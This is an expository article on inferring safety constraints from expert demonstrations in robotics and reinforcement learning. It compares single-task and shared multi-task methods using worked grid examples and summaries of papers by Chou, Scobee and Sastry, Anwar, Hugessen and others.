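# Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations: Constraints Shared Across Tasks and Constraints Tied to One Trajectory

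## What it means to learn a constraint from demonstrations

In robotics and machine learning, learning constraints from demonstrations means that a program tries to infer what an expert, usually a person, was avoiding from a recording of the expert doing a task safely. People use this approach because many safety rules are hard to write down. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a household robot that has to make toast or clean the dishes. A human helper would know not to break the plates, and the owner would never think to mention it. That rule applies to whatever the robot does in that kitchen. Other rules apply to only one task, and a recording of one task has no label to indicate which kind of rule the expert was following.

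### The forward problem and the inverse problem

It helps to start from the expert's side. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, write a task $\Pi$ as an optimisation problem over trajectories $\xi$, where a trajectory is a sequence of states and control inputs:

$$\min_{\xi}\; c_\Pi(\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar\phi(\xi)\in\bar{\mathcal S},\qquad \phi_\Pi(\xi)\in\mathcal S_\Pi,\qquad \phi(\xi)\in\mathcal S.$$

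Here $c_\Pi$ is the cost of the task, such as path length or time. The set $\bar{\mathcal S}$ represents the known constraints shared by every task, such as the robot's dynamics and motor limits. The set $\mathcal S_\Pi$ represents the known constraints specific to this task, which are its start and goal. The last constraint is unknown. The function $\phi$ maps a trajectory into the constraint space, where the unknown constraint is stated. This space would be positions for a robot that must avoid an obstacle, and the slope under the wheels for one that slips on steep ground.

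The expert solves this forward problem. In the inverse problem, the learner uses the trajectories, their costs and the known constraints to try to infer the safe set $\mathcal S$ or, equivalently, its complement, the unsafe set $\mathcal A$.

### Cheaper routes as evidence

Chou and colleagues use safe demonstrations to generate examples of unsafe behaviour, so nobody has to demonstrate it. They assume that the learner knows the cost and that the demonstration is optimal, meaning no safe trajectory does the task at lower cost. Any trajectory that has a lower cost and meets all the known constraints must then break the unknown one, because otherwise the expert would have taken it.

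A robot moves on a three-by-three grid of square cells. It can step to any neighbouring cell, at cost 1 for a straight step and $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ for a diagonal one. The expert has to get from the middle-left cell to the middle-right cell. Going straight through the centre would cost 2, but the expert steps diagonally up to the top-middle cell and diagonally down again, which costs 2.83.

The straight route was open to the expert and cheaper, so it must contain an unsafe cell. Two of its three cells are the start and the goal, where the expert actually stood, and that leaves the centre. No other route costs less than 2.83 (three steps already cost at least 3), so the learner can conclude nothing more:

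| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | unknown | safe | unknown |
| Middle | safe (start) | unsafe | safe (goal) |
| Bottom | unknown | unknown | unknown |

A detour through the bottom-middle cell has the same cost as the one the expert took, so the expert may have avoided that cell for safety or may have had to pick one of the two detours. Before the demonstration, there were $2^9=512$ possible unsafe sets. With four cells settled, $2^5=32$ remain.

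The example is easy because the more efficient route had only one unvisited cell. When a more efficient route crosses ten unvisited cells, the learner can infer only that at least one of them is unsafe. It then has to combine many such clues, which Chou and colleagues do with an integer program.

The inference also depends heavily on its two premises. If the expert's cost may exceed the best safe cost by a fraction $\delta$, only routes cheaper than the demonstration's cost divided by $1+\delta$ are sure to be unsafe. With $\delta=0.5$ that threshold is 1.89, so the learner can no longer infer anything about the centre from the straight route, which has cost 2. If the learner does not know the cost, it cannot rule out that the expert simply preferred the top row.

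### Local and global constraints

The expert then does a second task on the same floor, from bottom-left to bottom-right, and walks straight along the bottom row. No shorter route exists, so this demonstration reveals no new unsafe cells, but it shows that three more cells are safe. If the same cells are unsafe in both tasks, the learner can pool the recordings. Only the two top corners then remain unknown, which leaves $2^2=4$ possible unsafe sets. A learner who cannot assume that the tasks share unsafe cells must treat them separately, with 32 possible sets for the first task and 64 for the second.

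A constraint is global, or shared, if the learner assumes that it holds in every task of some family. It is local if the learner infers it from one trajectory or task and claims only that it holds there. The drop from 32 to 4 depends on the global assumption, which can be wrong. For example, the robot may have been carrying a full glass in the first task, and the centre may have a thick rug. A learner that pools the recordings will then needlessly keep the robot off the rug even when it carries nothing. More seriously, it will treat the bottom row as safe with the glass, although the expert only crossed it without one. Later recordings can reveal some of these mistakes. If the expert crosses the centre in a third task, none of the 512 sets fits all the recordings, and the learner has to abandon the assumption of a single shared constraint.

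These terms for the distinction come from the related-work section of the 2018 paper by Chou and colleagues. They call earlier methods, including those of Li and Berenson (2016) and Mehr, Horowitz and Dragan (2016), "inherently local since only one trajectory or task is provided". Their own method aims to learn a constraint shared across tasks. Their reason doesn't seem quite right, though, because in one of their own experiments they recover the steepest slope a robot may drive on from a single trajectory over hilly ground, and that limit isn't specific to the route. A single demonstration can support a global constraint if we assume that the same rule holds elsewhere. The distinction should therefore probably be based on where the constraint is assumed to hold rather than on the number of demonstrations.

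The word "local" also has a second, unrelated use. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, call a demonstration locally optimal if no nearby trajectory has a lower cost. Someone who walks round a pillar on the left, when the right side would have been shorter, may give a locally optimal demonstration, since no small change to the path improves it. A learner can still infer a global constraint from such demonstrations. But the cheaper-route argument fails for them as it stands, because the shorter route on the right may be safe.

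### Why a penalty is not a constraint

The better-known way to learn from an expert is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell studied in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). It uses a Markov decision process, a model with states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state and action. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. IRL starts with the expert's behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal.

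On the grid, IRL could explain the detour by an extra penalty for entering the centre. Any penalty above 0.83 makes the detour preferable to the straight route. Learning a constraint instead therefore needs a justification beyond explaining the detour.

Treating a state as forbidden and giving it a penalty can explain the same demonstrations but lead to different behavior when the task changes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) give an example in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The shortest path to a goal earns a reward of 10 and passes through a certain state, the second shortest earns 9 and avoids it, and the expert always takes the second. One learner concludes that the state is forbidden, while another gives it a penalty a little larger than 1, say 1.5. Both predict the expert perfectly. In a new environment, the shortest path still earns 10 but the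 second shortest earns only 8. The first learner's agent still avoids the state, but the second learner's agent goes through it, because 10 minus the penalty is 8.5, which is more than 8. The second agent behaves correctly if the expert merely disliked the state, but the demonstrations are not enough to determine which reading is right. Chou and colleagues argue that for a collision, it is better to treat the state as forbidden.

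A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps reward and constraint apart. The agent solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_j(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\epsilon_j\ \text{ for every } j,$$

where $\gamma$ discounts the future, and each $c_j$ is a cost with its own limit $\epsilon_j$. ("Cost" here measures how badly an action offends against a constraint. In the forward problem above it was the thing the expert minimises.) If costs are never negative and the limit is zero, the constraint is hard: the agent may never incur the cost. A limit above zero makes it soft, and the agent may now and then do something costly as long as the average stays within bounds. The grid is a CMDP with a hard constraint, where the centre has cost 1 and the limit is 0.

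On the grid, a penalty of a million would certainly work as a hard constraint, but the demonstration gives only a lower bound of 0.83, so the larger value has to come from somewhere else. With soft constraints, even a very large penalty can't always replace the constraint. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent with a single state and two actions, neither of which it may choose more than half the time. The only safe policy is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin. Any reward function that makes this policy optimal must value both actions equally, so always choosing the first action is also optimal, although it breaks the limit.

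They also show that one penalty may not work for two tasks. Suppose the first task rewards both actions equally and the second task rewards the second action by 1 more. For the first task, a shared penalty would have to be equal for both actions, and for the second, it would have to be 1 higher for the second action. No single function can do both. Kim and colleagues reply that their method gives the learned constraint a different weight in each task, so this result does not apply to it. In the example, a penalty of 1 on the second action, weighted zero in the first task and one in the second, does make the coin toss optimal in both.

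### Why the demonstrations leave several constraints standing

Four unsafe sets were still possible on the grid after two tasks, and more demonstrations of the same kind will be of limited help. A top corner is never a shortcut between two other cells, because going from top-middle to middle-left through the corner has length 2, while the diagonal step has length 1.41. A shortest-path demonstration therefore cannot prove a top corner unsafe. It can only show that the corner is safe, if the task starts or ends there. Chou and colleagues found the same limit on a 5×5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle. Four demonstrations reduced about 33.5 million possible unsafe sets to three, and no further task could distinguish between those three.

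A problem is ill-posed when its data do not determine a single answer. If the reward is unknown as well as the constraint, the ambiguity is worse, because many pairs of reward and constraint explain the same behaviour. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this is why methods that learn constraints from demonstrations generally assume the reward is known.

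Choosing the constraint that fits the recordings best is no cure either. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which added constraints would make the demonstrations most likely. They borrow the maximum-entropy model of IRL, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still presents as a way to resolve the ambiguity of IRL. In this model the expert picks a trajectory with probability

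$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z},$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the total reward and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all permitted trajectories. On the grid, let the reward be minus the path cost and count only the three two-step routes. With nothing forbidden, the expert's detour has probability 0.23. Forbid the centre and it rises to 0.5. Forbid the bottom-middle cell too and it rises to 1, although there is no evidence at all against that cell.

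Adding constraints can keep raising the likelihood of the demonstrations until only the demonstrated behaviour is allowed. Kim and colleagues complain that the constraints learned in earlier work often forbid everything the expert did not do, and then transfer poorly to a new task. Scobee and Sastry limit this tendency by looking for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data well. Another remedy is to assume the shape of the unsafe region. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) includes an experiment with two demonstrations of a simulated robot arm pushing a block, where recovering the unsafe region was "very ill-posed" until the experimenters assumed that it was a box.

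Another option is to stop trying to find the true constraint. Abbeel and Ng (2004) took this approach with rewards in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but its policy performs nearly as well as the expert when measured by that function.

Four approaches deal with the ambiguity in different ways. Methods that work from one trajectory or one task, like the two from 2016, infer a constraint only for that trajectory or task. Chou and colleagues pool demonstrations from many tasks, add routes that score better on the task than the demonstrated ones as unsafe examples, and recover a shared unsafe set state by state. Kim and colleagues also pool tasks, but they look for a constraint under which a newly trained agent is about as safe as the expert and earns at least as much reward, whether or not it is the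 true constraint. Lindner and colleagues do not use the rewards, and permit only behaviour whose expected total of each relevant feature matches that of a mixture of the experts' behaviours.

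## Constraints inferred from one trajectory or one task

A learner that never applies what it inferred from one task to another can't make the mistakes that pooling caused in the example of the full glass. This restriction does little harm in a lot of robot work, because a robot that has learned a task, such as taking cups off a shelf, will mostly have to repeat that task.

Local methods can also work with less data, sometimes only one recording. Unlike the cheaper-route argument, several of the methods below don't require knowing what the expert was trying to minimise or assuming that the expert minimised it well.

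### One recording of one movement

In *Learning Object Orientation Constraints and Guiding Constraints for Narrow Passages*, Li and Berenson (2016) teach a robot tasks such as taking a nut off a stud or a cup off a shelf. A standard planner tries random movements until some of them form a path from start to goal. It has trouble finding a path through a narrow gap because nearly every random movement ends in a collision, and it lacks the constraint that a cup of water must stay upright. A person does the task once while a motion-capture system records the object's pose (its position and orientation). The program also gets a geometric model of the scene.

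The program first constrains orientation by measuring how far the object turned about each of three axes during the recording. If the object turned more than 45 degrees about an axis, the program leaves that axis free. Otherwise it limits rotation about that axis to the range in the recording. A person carrying a cup of water will tip it by a few degrees at most, so the robot may tip it only that far.

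The program then looks for narrow passages. It samples random poses near each recorded pose, within the orientation limits, and uses the scene model to check which are feasible, meaning free of collisions and reachable from the recorded pose in a straight line. The share of feasible samples measures how much room the object has. When the demonstrator lifts a tyre off a hub, this share starts close to zero and rises close to one once the tyre is clear. The program cuts the trajectory where the share jumps. In each tight segment, it draws a box round the feasible samples and shrinks it towards the recorded poses until more than half of the samples inside are feasible or the box holds little besides the recorded poses. The planner then searches only inside these boxes.

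In simulation, the planner had fifty attempts at each of four tyre-changing tasks, with three minutes per attempt. Without the learned constraints, it solved none of the tasks. With the boxes alone, it succeeded in 184 of 200 attempts. With the orientation limits as well, it succeeded in all 200, with average times from 0.3 seconds for removing a nut to 35 seconds for hanging a tyre. When Li and Berenson gave planners without the learned constraints thirty minutes per attempt and ten attempts per task, only one attempt succeeded, removing a nut in 685 seconds.

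These results are mostly about speed, though, and only part of the method infers a safety rule. The boxes follow from a scene model the robot already had, and a pose outside them is an unpromising place to search, not a dangerous one. Only the orientation limit comes from the person's behaviour alone, and Li and Berenson acknowledge that their program wrongly found one for taking the tyre off. The false limit cut planning time by 59%, but it could block the only solution if a new obstacle forced the robot to turn the tyre much further. They suggest also running an ordinary planner, which would find such solutions. That works for the tyre, but it would let the robot spill the water from the cup, and the robot can't determine from the recording which case it is in.

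Mehr, Horowitz and Dragan (2016), in *Inferring and assisting with constraints in shared autonomy*, consider a person with a motor impairment who steers a robot arm carrying a glass. The arm must not tilt too far, and the interface is too slow and coarse for the person to control the tilt well, although a computer could do it easily. Their method infers the constraint from the operator's input during the task and bases its help on how certain the inference is. According to Chou and colleagues, the method infers the constraint in a feature space and then learns how to map it back to the task space. A local constraint is enough here because it has to hold only until the glass is on the table. The operator also stays at the controls and may notice a wrong inference, a safeguard that a robot working alone lacks.

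### What people do the same way every time

Calinon, Guenter and Billard (2007), in *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot*, compare several recordings of the same skill and treat whatever stays the same as a constraint and whatever varies as a matter of choice. In one example, a robot has to grab the white queen on a chessboard and push it two squares forward. The recordings vary at the beginning, because the hand can reach the queen along many paths, but they nearly coincide when the hand grips the piece and pushes it past its neighbours.

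To record a skill, the demonstrator stands behind a small humanoid robot and moves its arms. The robot stores its joint angles, the positions of its hands, their positions relative to the object, and whether each hand is open. The program then stretches the recordings in time to line them up, and compresses them into fewer dimensions that keep at least 98% of the spread. It fits a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to the result, and uses the mixture to compute the average movement and a covariance matrix for each moment. The matrix describes how widely the recordings scatter around the average and how the variables vary together.

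In a new situation the robot looks for the movement that deviates least from the average where the scatter was small. With a single variable $x$, a simplified version of this would be to minimise

$$\sum_t\frac{(x_t-\hat x_t)^2}{\sigma_t^2},$$

where $\hat x_t$ is the average at time $t$ and $\sigma_t$ the scatter. If the hand's position varied by 10 cm on the way to the queen and by 0.5 cm at the grip, an error of 1 cm costs 0.01 on the way and 4 at the grip.

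The type of constraint can also change during a movement. Calinon and colleagues describe a robot that picks up a ball and drops it into a basket. The basket stays in place, but the ball starts in a different position each time. Across the recordings, the hand's position is consistent relative to the ball at the pick-up and relative to the room at the drop. A program that used only one frame of reference for the whole movement would fail at either the pick-up or the drop.

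Related methods vary this scheme. *Statistical learning by imitation of competing constraints in joint space and task space* (Calinon and Billard, 2008) describes a controller for skills in which joint angles and hand positions matter at the same time. The controller reproduces the statistics of the movement in both. *Learning robot skills through motion segmentation and constraints extraction* (Pais et al., 2013) presents a method that cuts demonstrations of one skill into segments and then extracts constraints. *Demonstration-guided motion planning* (Ye and Alterovitz, 2011) adds a planner. According to Li and Berenson, the method learns a cost function from several demonstrations, and the planner searches for a feasible path with low cost, so the robot can cope with an obstacle that wasn't there during the demonstrations. Both the weighted deviation and the cost function treat a constraint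 as a penalty, so the robot may give up some precision at the grip if this reduces the penalty enough elsewhere.

Inferring a constraint from low variation is also unreliable, because the low variation may come from habit. If someone always reaches for a cup with the right elbow raised, the elbow will vary little across the recordings, and nothing in them will distinguish this habit from a constraint. More repetitions by the same person only make the regularity look more certain. Low variation may also come from recording too few situations. If the ball had lain in the same place in every recording, the hand's position in the room at pick-up would have looked just as constrained as its position relative to the ball, and the robot would have reached for an empty spot the next time someone moved the ball. Guenter, Hersch and colleagues (2007), in *Reinforcement learning for imitating constrained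 reaching movements*, make the general point that a demonstrator shows only some of the ways to do a task.

So variety among the recordings matters much more than their number. Using different people, varying the object's position and placing an obstacle in the usual path would all help keep the same habits from appearing in every recording.

The opposite error seems more dangerous. Suppose half of the recordings pass a pillar on the left and half on the right. Positions beside the pillar vary widely, so the program gives position little weight there, and the average path leads straight into the pillar. High variation shows that several paths are safe, but the paths between them may not be.

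### The constraint that best explains the behaviour

A known reward makes it possible to compare what the expert did with what the expert would have done without the constraint, which none of these methods can do. Scobee and Sastry describe a general model of cars that includes speeds up to 500 km/h, when the actual road has a limit of 100. Recordings from that road that never show more than 100 are strong evidence for a limit if unconstrained drivers would go faster, but hardly any evidence if they would choose to drive at 80 anyway.

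They call the model without the unknown constraint the nominal model. Let $C$ be a set of state-action pairs that one might add to it as forbidden. In the maximum-entropy model, the probability of $N$ demonstrations $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$ is

$$P(\mathcal D\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N}e^{\beta R(\xi_i)}$$

if none of them breaks $C$, and zero otherwise. The number $\beta$ describes how closely the expert maximises the reward, with $\beta=0$ for random behaviour. The rewards of the demonstrations don't depend on $C$, so the only way to make the demonstrations more likely is to shrink $Z(C)$, the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all permitted trajectories. Every trajectory that $C$ rules out takes its term out of this sum. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that rules out as much probable behaviour as possible without ruling out any demonstration.

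If $C$ can be any set at all, the most likely choice is always to forbid everything outside the demonstrations, as happened on the grid. Scobee and Sastry mention two ways around this, a library of plausible constraints and a penalty on size, but use another. Their algorithm considers only minimal constraints, each of which forbids a single state, a single action or a single feature. It adds them one at a time:

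1. For each minimal constraint, compute the share of trajectories that would run into it under the current model.
2. Pick the constraint with the largest share among those that no demonstration violates.
3. Add it to the model, unless it improves the fit too little. In that case, stop.

Finding the best combination of several constraints is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method. However, after adding $i$ constraints, the greedy procedure is guaranteed to have ruled out at least $1-\left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^i$ of the probability that the best $i$ constraints would rule out. This bound is 75% for two constraints and never falls below 63%.

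The stopping rule measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathcal D}\,\|\,P_C)=\sum_\xi P_{\mathcal D}(\xi)\log\frac{P_{\mathcal D}(\xi)}{P_C(\xi)},$$

where $P_{\mathcal D}(\xi)$ is the share of demonstrations that follow trajectory $\xi$ and $P_C(\xi)$ is its probability under the model with constraint $C$. It is zero when the two distributions agree. The algorithm stops when the next constraint would lower it by no more than a chosen threshold.

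In the grid, the threshold determines which constraints the algorithm accepts. With the three two-step routes and $\beta=1$, the straight route has probability 0.53 and each detour 0.23. The algorithm forbids the centre first because this rules out more probability than forbidding the bottom-middle cell, and the divergence falls from 1.46 to 0.69. Forbidding the bottom-middle cell as well reduces it to 0. Scobee and Sastry use a threshold of 0.1 in their experiments, and with that value the algorithm would accept both constraints, including the unfounded one on the bottom-middle cell. It would accept the centre alone only with a threshold between about 0.69 and 0.76.

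Collecting more demonstrations of the same detour wouldn't change this calculation, because the divergence depends on the proportions of the different trajectories and not on their number. Scobee and Sastry chose it for that reason, so that recording more demonstrations wouldn't by itself move the stopping point. But the rule therefore treats one walk along the top the same as a hundred, even though one is no evidence against the bottom-middle cell and a hundred are very strong evidence under this model, since a free choice would produce them with probability $2^{-100}$. This is consistent with their own results, in which the algorithm, given fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, could match the demonstrations closely and still get many of its constraints wrong.

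The algorithm did well with more data. Scobee and Sastry tested it on a 9×9 grid where an agent must get from the bottom-left to the bottom-right corner, and where the true model forbids certain states, an action and a feature. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm picked out a feature, then an action, then states, in line with the true constraints, but it missed the ban on diagonal steps up and to the left. An agent heading right would almost never take such a step even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations is unsurprising. The omission is harmless for this task, but if somebody reused the result for a goal in the top-left corner, the agent would take the forbidden step.

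They also recorded 16 volunteers who walked round an obstacle on the floor. The exact reward a walking person maximises isn't known, so they first estimated one by IRL from walks across the empty floor. The algorithm then found an obstacle in the middle. It missed some of the obstacle's cells, because the ones it marked already made visits to the others unlikely, and it wrongly marked three free cells. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle but could also have marked more free cells.

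The derivation is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes and the number of states is finite. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend it to random outcomes and estimate the expert's risk tolerance in the same computation. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) describes how to approximate a continuous system with a finite table and reports that, for a pendulum, constraints inferred using the table carry over well to the original system.

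### Replacing the list with a neural network

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list of forbidden states with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, which gives each state-action pair a value between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A list becomes unmanageable when a state consists of 113 numbers, as it does for one of the paper's simulated robots. For a whole trajectory $\tau$, $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ is the product of the values of its state-action pairs.

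Training alternates between two steps. An agent learns to earn as much reward as it can while staying within what the network currently allows. The network then changes in the direction

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau_i)-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\hat\tau_j),$$

where the $\tau_i$ are the expert's trajectories and the $\hat\tau_j$ the agent's. This raises the network's values where the expert goes and lowers them where only the agent goes. When the agent behaves like the expert, the two sums cancel. The network is in effect a classifier that tries to tell the expert from the agent, and *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still describes learning from a single task in this way. The agent learns by trial and error in a simulator, so nobody has to supply the transition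 probabilities. To keep the network from overfitting, Anwar and colleagues add a penalty proportional to $1-\zeta_\theta$, summed over the trajectories of both the expert and the agent. Forbidding something then has a price, which it has to repay by explaining the expert better.

In one of their tests, an agent should drive clockwise round a track and earns 3 points whenever it moves onto a tile with a dollar sign. Without a constraint, it learns to step back and forth on one such tile. In two other tests, simulated robots called HalfCheetah and Ant earn reward for covering distance and can do this more easily by going backwards, but a hidden constraint forbids positions beyond a line behind the start. The method reached the expert's level in these tests, as did a baseline adapted from GAIL, a well-known imitation method that also trains a classifier to recognise the expert.

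The methods differed when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraint learned with Ant to two other agents, an Ant with two disabled legs and a simple point-shaped robot rewarded for circling. Both agents reached expert level with the network from the researchers' own method. With the constraints from the GAIL baseline and a plain classifier, the agents never broke the true constraint but earned even less reward than an agent that ignored it. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the baselines had forbidden too much. A learner can always get a perfect safety score by forbidding nearly everything, so violation counts are of little use without reward figures.

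The transfer to the point robot also needed some human help. Most of the 113 numbers in Ant's state describe its own body, so for that experiment Anwar and colleagues trained the network on position alone, in effect telling the learner that the constraint depends only on position.

### When ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is enough

According to Kim and colleagues, this kind of training differs from IRL in the inner loop, where the agent solves a constrained problem instead of an ordinary one. The usual method is to subtract the cost, weighted by $\lambda$, from the reward and adjust $\lambda$ until the agent stays within the limit. That leaves three nested problems, for the constraint, the weight and the policy, which are hard to train together. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the question of whether one could fold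 the constraint into the reward and use a classic IRL algorithm instead.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show when this works for a single task. Write $J(\pi,f)$ for the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy and $r$ for the known reward. The three nested problems are

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\big[J(\pi_E,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,r-\lambda c)\big].$$

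The weight and the cost appear only as the product $\lambda c$. If every positive multiple of an allowed cost function is also allowed, the learner can drop $\lambda$ and search for the product directly. On the grid, a cost function that can't exceed 0.5 would need a weight to reach the penalty of 0.83 that explains the detour, while one without an upper bound can take the value 0.9. Anwar and colleagues' network can't output more than 1, so it needs the weight.

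Hugessen and colleagues need stronger conditions to reduce the whole problem to IRL. The rewards and costs must both be weighted sums of the same bounded features, with any weights allowed, and the set of policies must be compact (roughly, closed and bounded). Then every solution of a suitable IRL problem also solves the constraint problem.

Hugessen and colleagues compared plain IRL, given a known reward, with the version of Anwar and colleagues' method in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used five simulated robots from that benchmark, with five training runs each. IRL had fewer violations on nearly every summary statistic, and its rewards were as good or a little better. With some modifications, IRL was also significantly better on every summary of the rewards. The modification that helped most was a penalty on large learned costs. In another test,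 20%, 50% or 80% of the "expert" recordings for one robot contained violations. Both methods still kept violations close to zero, and IRL's rewards were significantly higher only at 20%. Results varied a lot between training runs, and the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so Hugessen and colleagues don't claim that IRL is always better. They do show that the extra loop isn't obviously worth the trouble.

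This doesn't contradict the argument that a penalty is not a constraint, which was about what happens when the reward changes. For that case, Hugessen and colleagues recommend carrying over the learned cost as a constraint and finding a new weight for it in the new task. Their main experiments don't test this, since they score each agent on the task it learned from. Ties can occur even within one task, as in the coin-toss example, but the version of IRL they use adds a bonus for random behaviour, which would favour the coin toss.

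### Forbidding too much

Kim and colleagues raise the main objection to single-task methods, which is that the learned constraint tends to forbid whatever the expert didn't do. This is harmless as long as nothing changes, because the robot repeats what the expert did, which was safe. But suppose a learner on the grid has forbidden everything except the three cells on the expert's detour, and someone then leaves a box in the top-middle cell. The robot has no permitted route left, although it could easily have gone along the bottom.

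Defenders can answer that these methods discourage constraints, for example through Scobee and Sastry's threshold or Anwar and colleagues' penalty. This does help. With enough demonstrations and a suitable threshold, few of the constraints inferred on the 9×9 grid were false, and Anwar and colleagues' network was permissive enough for new agents to reach expert level. It's less clear that the penalty explains the expert-level results, because Anwar and colleagues' ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method at a time) switched off two techniques for stabilising the training, but not the penalty. Their penalty also applies only to states that the expert or the agent visits. In other states, the network's value is extrapolated from similar ones. In Hugessen and colleagues' version, the penalty applies only to the expert's states, and the learned cost can grow freely everywhere else.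 This helps keep the expert's own behaviour permitted, but it doesn't answer the objection.

A penalty on constraints can make the learner forbid less, but it can't provide evidence about a cell that the expert had no reason to enter. In the grid example, whether the bottom-middle cell ends up forbidden depends on a threshold that somebody chose. If both tasks have the same unsafe cells, the recording of the second task shows whether that cell should be forbidden. This is the reason to pool tasks, and Kim and colleagues compare single-task and multi-task learning in a maze.

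The objection matters more because many researchers apply constraints learned from one task to other tasks. Li and Berenson's robot used what it had learned from one stud to put a nut on another, and it took the cup from a different place with an extra obstacle in the way. It succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts in both cases. Anwar and colleagues transfer their constraint to agents with different bodies and different rewards. The slope limit that Chou and colleagues recovered from a single drive is another example. In each case, it is plausible that the constraint applies more widely because of knowledge from outside the recording, for example that spilling depends on tilt and not on which shelf the cup came from.

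The choice of constraint space also affects how much harm an overly strict constraint can do. If the learner decides separately whether each location is safe, it may rule out any place the expert did not visit, and the robot can get stuck. If it learns only a limit on tilt, and the expert never tipped the cup more than four degrees when ten would have been safe, the limit will be six degrees too strict, but the robot can still carry the cup anywhere in the house.

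## One unsafe set for all tasks, recovered state by state

Chou and colleagues make the strongest case for recovering the shared constraint itself. Once their method has found the set of unsafe states, an ordinary planner can handle a new start, goal or cost by rejecting every path that enters the set. The robot needs no further training for the new task, though Kim and colleagues doubt that it needs the true set at all.

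The first version, from 2018, requires the learner to know the robot's dynamics and exactly what the expert was minimising. Versions from 2019 and 2020 relax some of these requirements.

### An integer program over cells

The 2018 method divides the constraint space into cells $z_1,\dots,z_G$ and gives each cell a variable $\mathcal O(z_i)$, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Let $\xi_j$ be the demonstrations and $\hat\xi_k$ the cheaper trajectories that meet all the known constraints. An integer program then looks for values that satisfy two families of constraints:

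$$\sum_{z_i\in\phi(\xi_j)}\mathcal O(z_i)=0\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad\qquad \sum_{z_i\in\phi(\hat\xi_k)}\mathcal O(z_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } k.$$

Each sum runs over the cells the trajectory passes through. The first family requires every cell on a demonstration to be safe, and the second requires at least one unsafe cell on every lower-cost trajectory.

The cells of the three-by-three grid are numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left, so the first task goes from cell 4 to cell 6 and the centre is cell 5. The expert's detour gives $\mathcal O_4+\mathcal O_2+\mathcal O_6=0$ and the straight route gives $\mathcal O_4+\mathcal O_5+\mathcal O_6\ge1$. Together they imply $\mathcal O_5=1$. The second task adds $\mathcal O_7+\mathcal O_8+\mathcal O_9=0$. The variables for the top corners, $\mathcal O_1$ and $\mathcal O_3$, appear in no constraint, so four solutions remain.

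The program combines ambiguous evidence in the same way. If a route better than the expert's crosses two unvisited cells, and the expert walks through the first in a later task, the second must be unsafe. To test whether a cell must be unsafe, the program sets it to safe and tries to solve the problem again. If no solution exists, the cell must be unsafe. This takes at most one extra problem per cell, and a computer can solve these problems in parallel.

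When the data don't determine whether a cell is safe, Chou and colleagues add a preference, such as one for smooth sets, where neighbouring cells tend to have the same value. On the small grid, the smoothest of the 32 sets that fit the first recording has the centre as its only unsafe cell. This answer is sensible, but it depends on a guess about what unsafe regions usually look like. They also solve a relaxed version of the problem, in which each variable can take any value between 0 and 1, and interpret the values as probabilities.

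### Sampling the cheaper trajectories

On the small grid, we can easily list every route that scores better than the demonstrated one. A robot moving through continuous space has infinitely many such routes, and finding even one that obeys the robot's dynamics and reaches the goal is a planning problem. Chou and colleagues consider finding these routes the hardest part of the method.

Take a robot that must get from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$ in two steps of at most 1.5 metres each. The cost is the sum of the squared step lengths, and only the places where the robot stops have to be safe. The expert stops halfway at $(1,0.5)$, at a cost of 2.5. Stopping at $(x,y)$ instead would cost

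$$x^2+y^2+(2-x)^2+y^2=2+2(x-1)^2+2y^2,$$

which is less than 2.5 whenever $(x,y)$ lies within half a metre of $(1,0)$. Every point in that disc would have made a cheaper stop, and the robot could have reached all of them, so they must all be unsafe.

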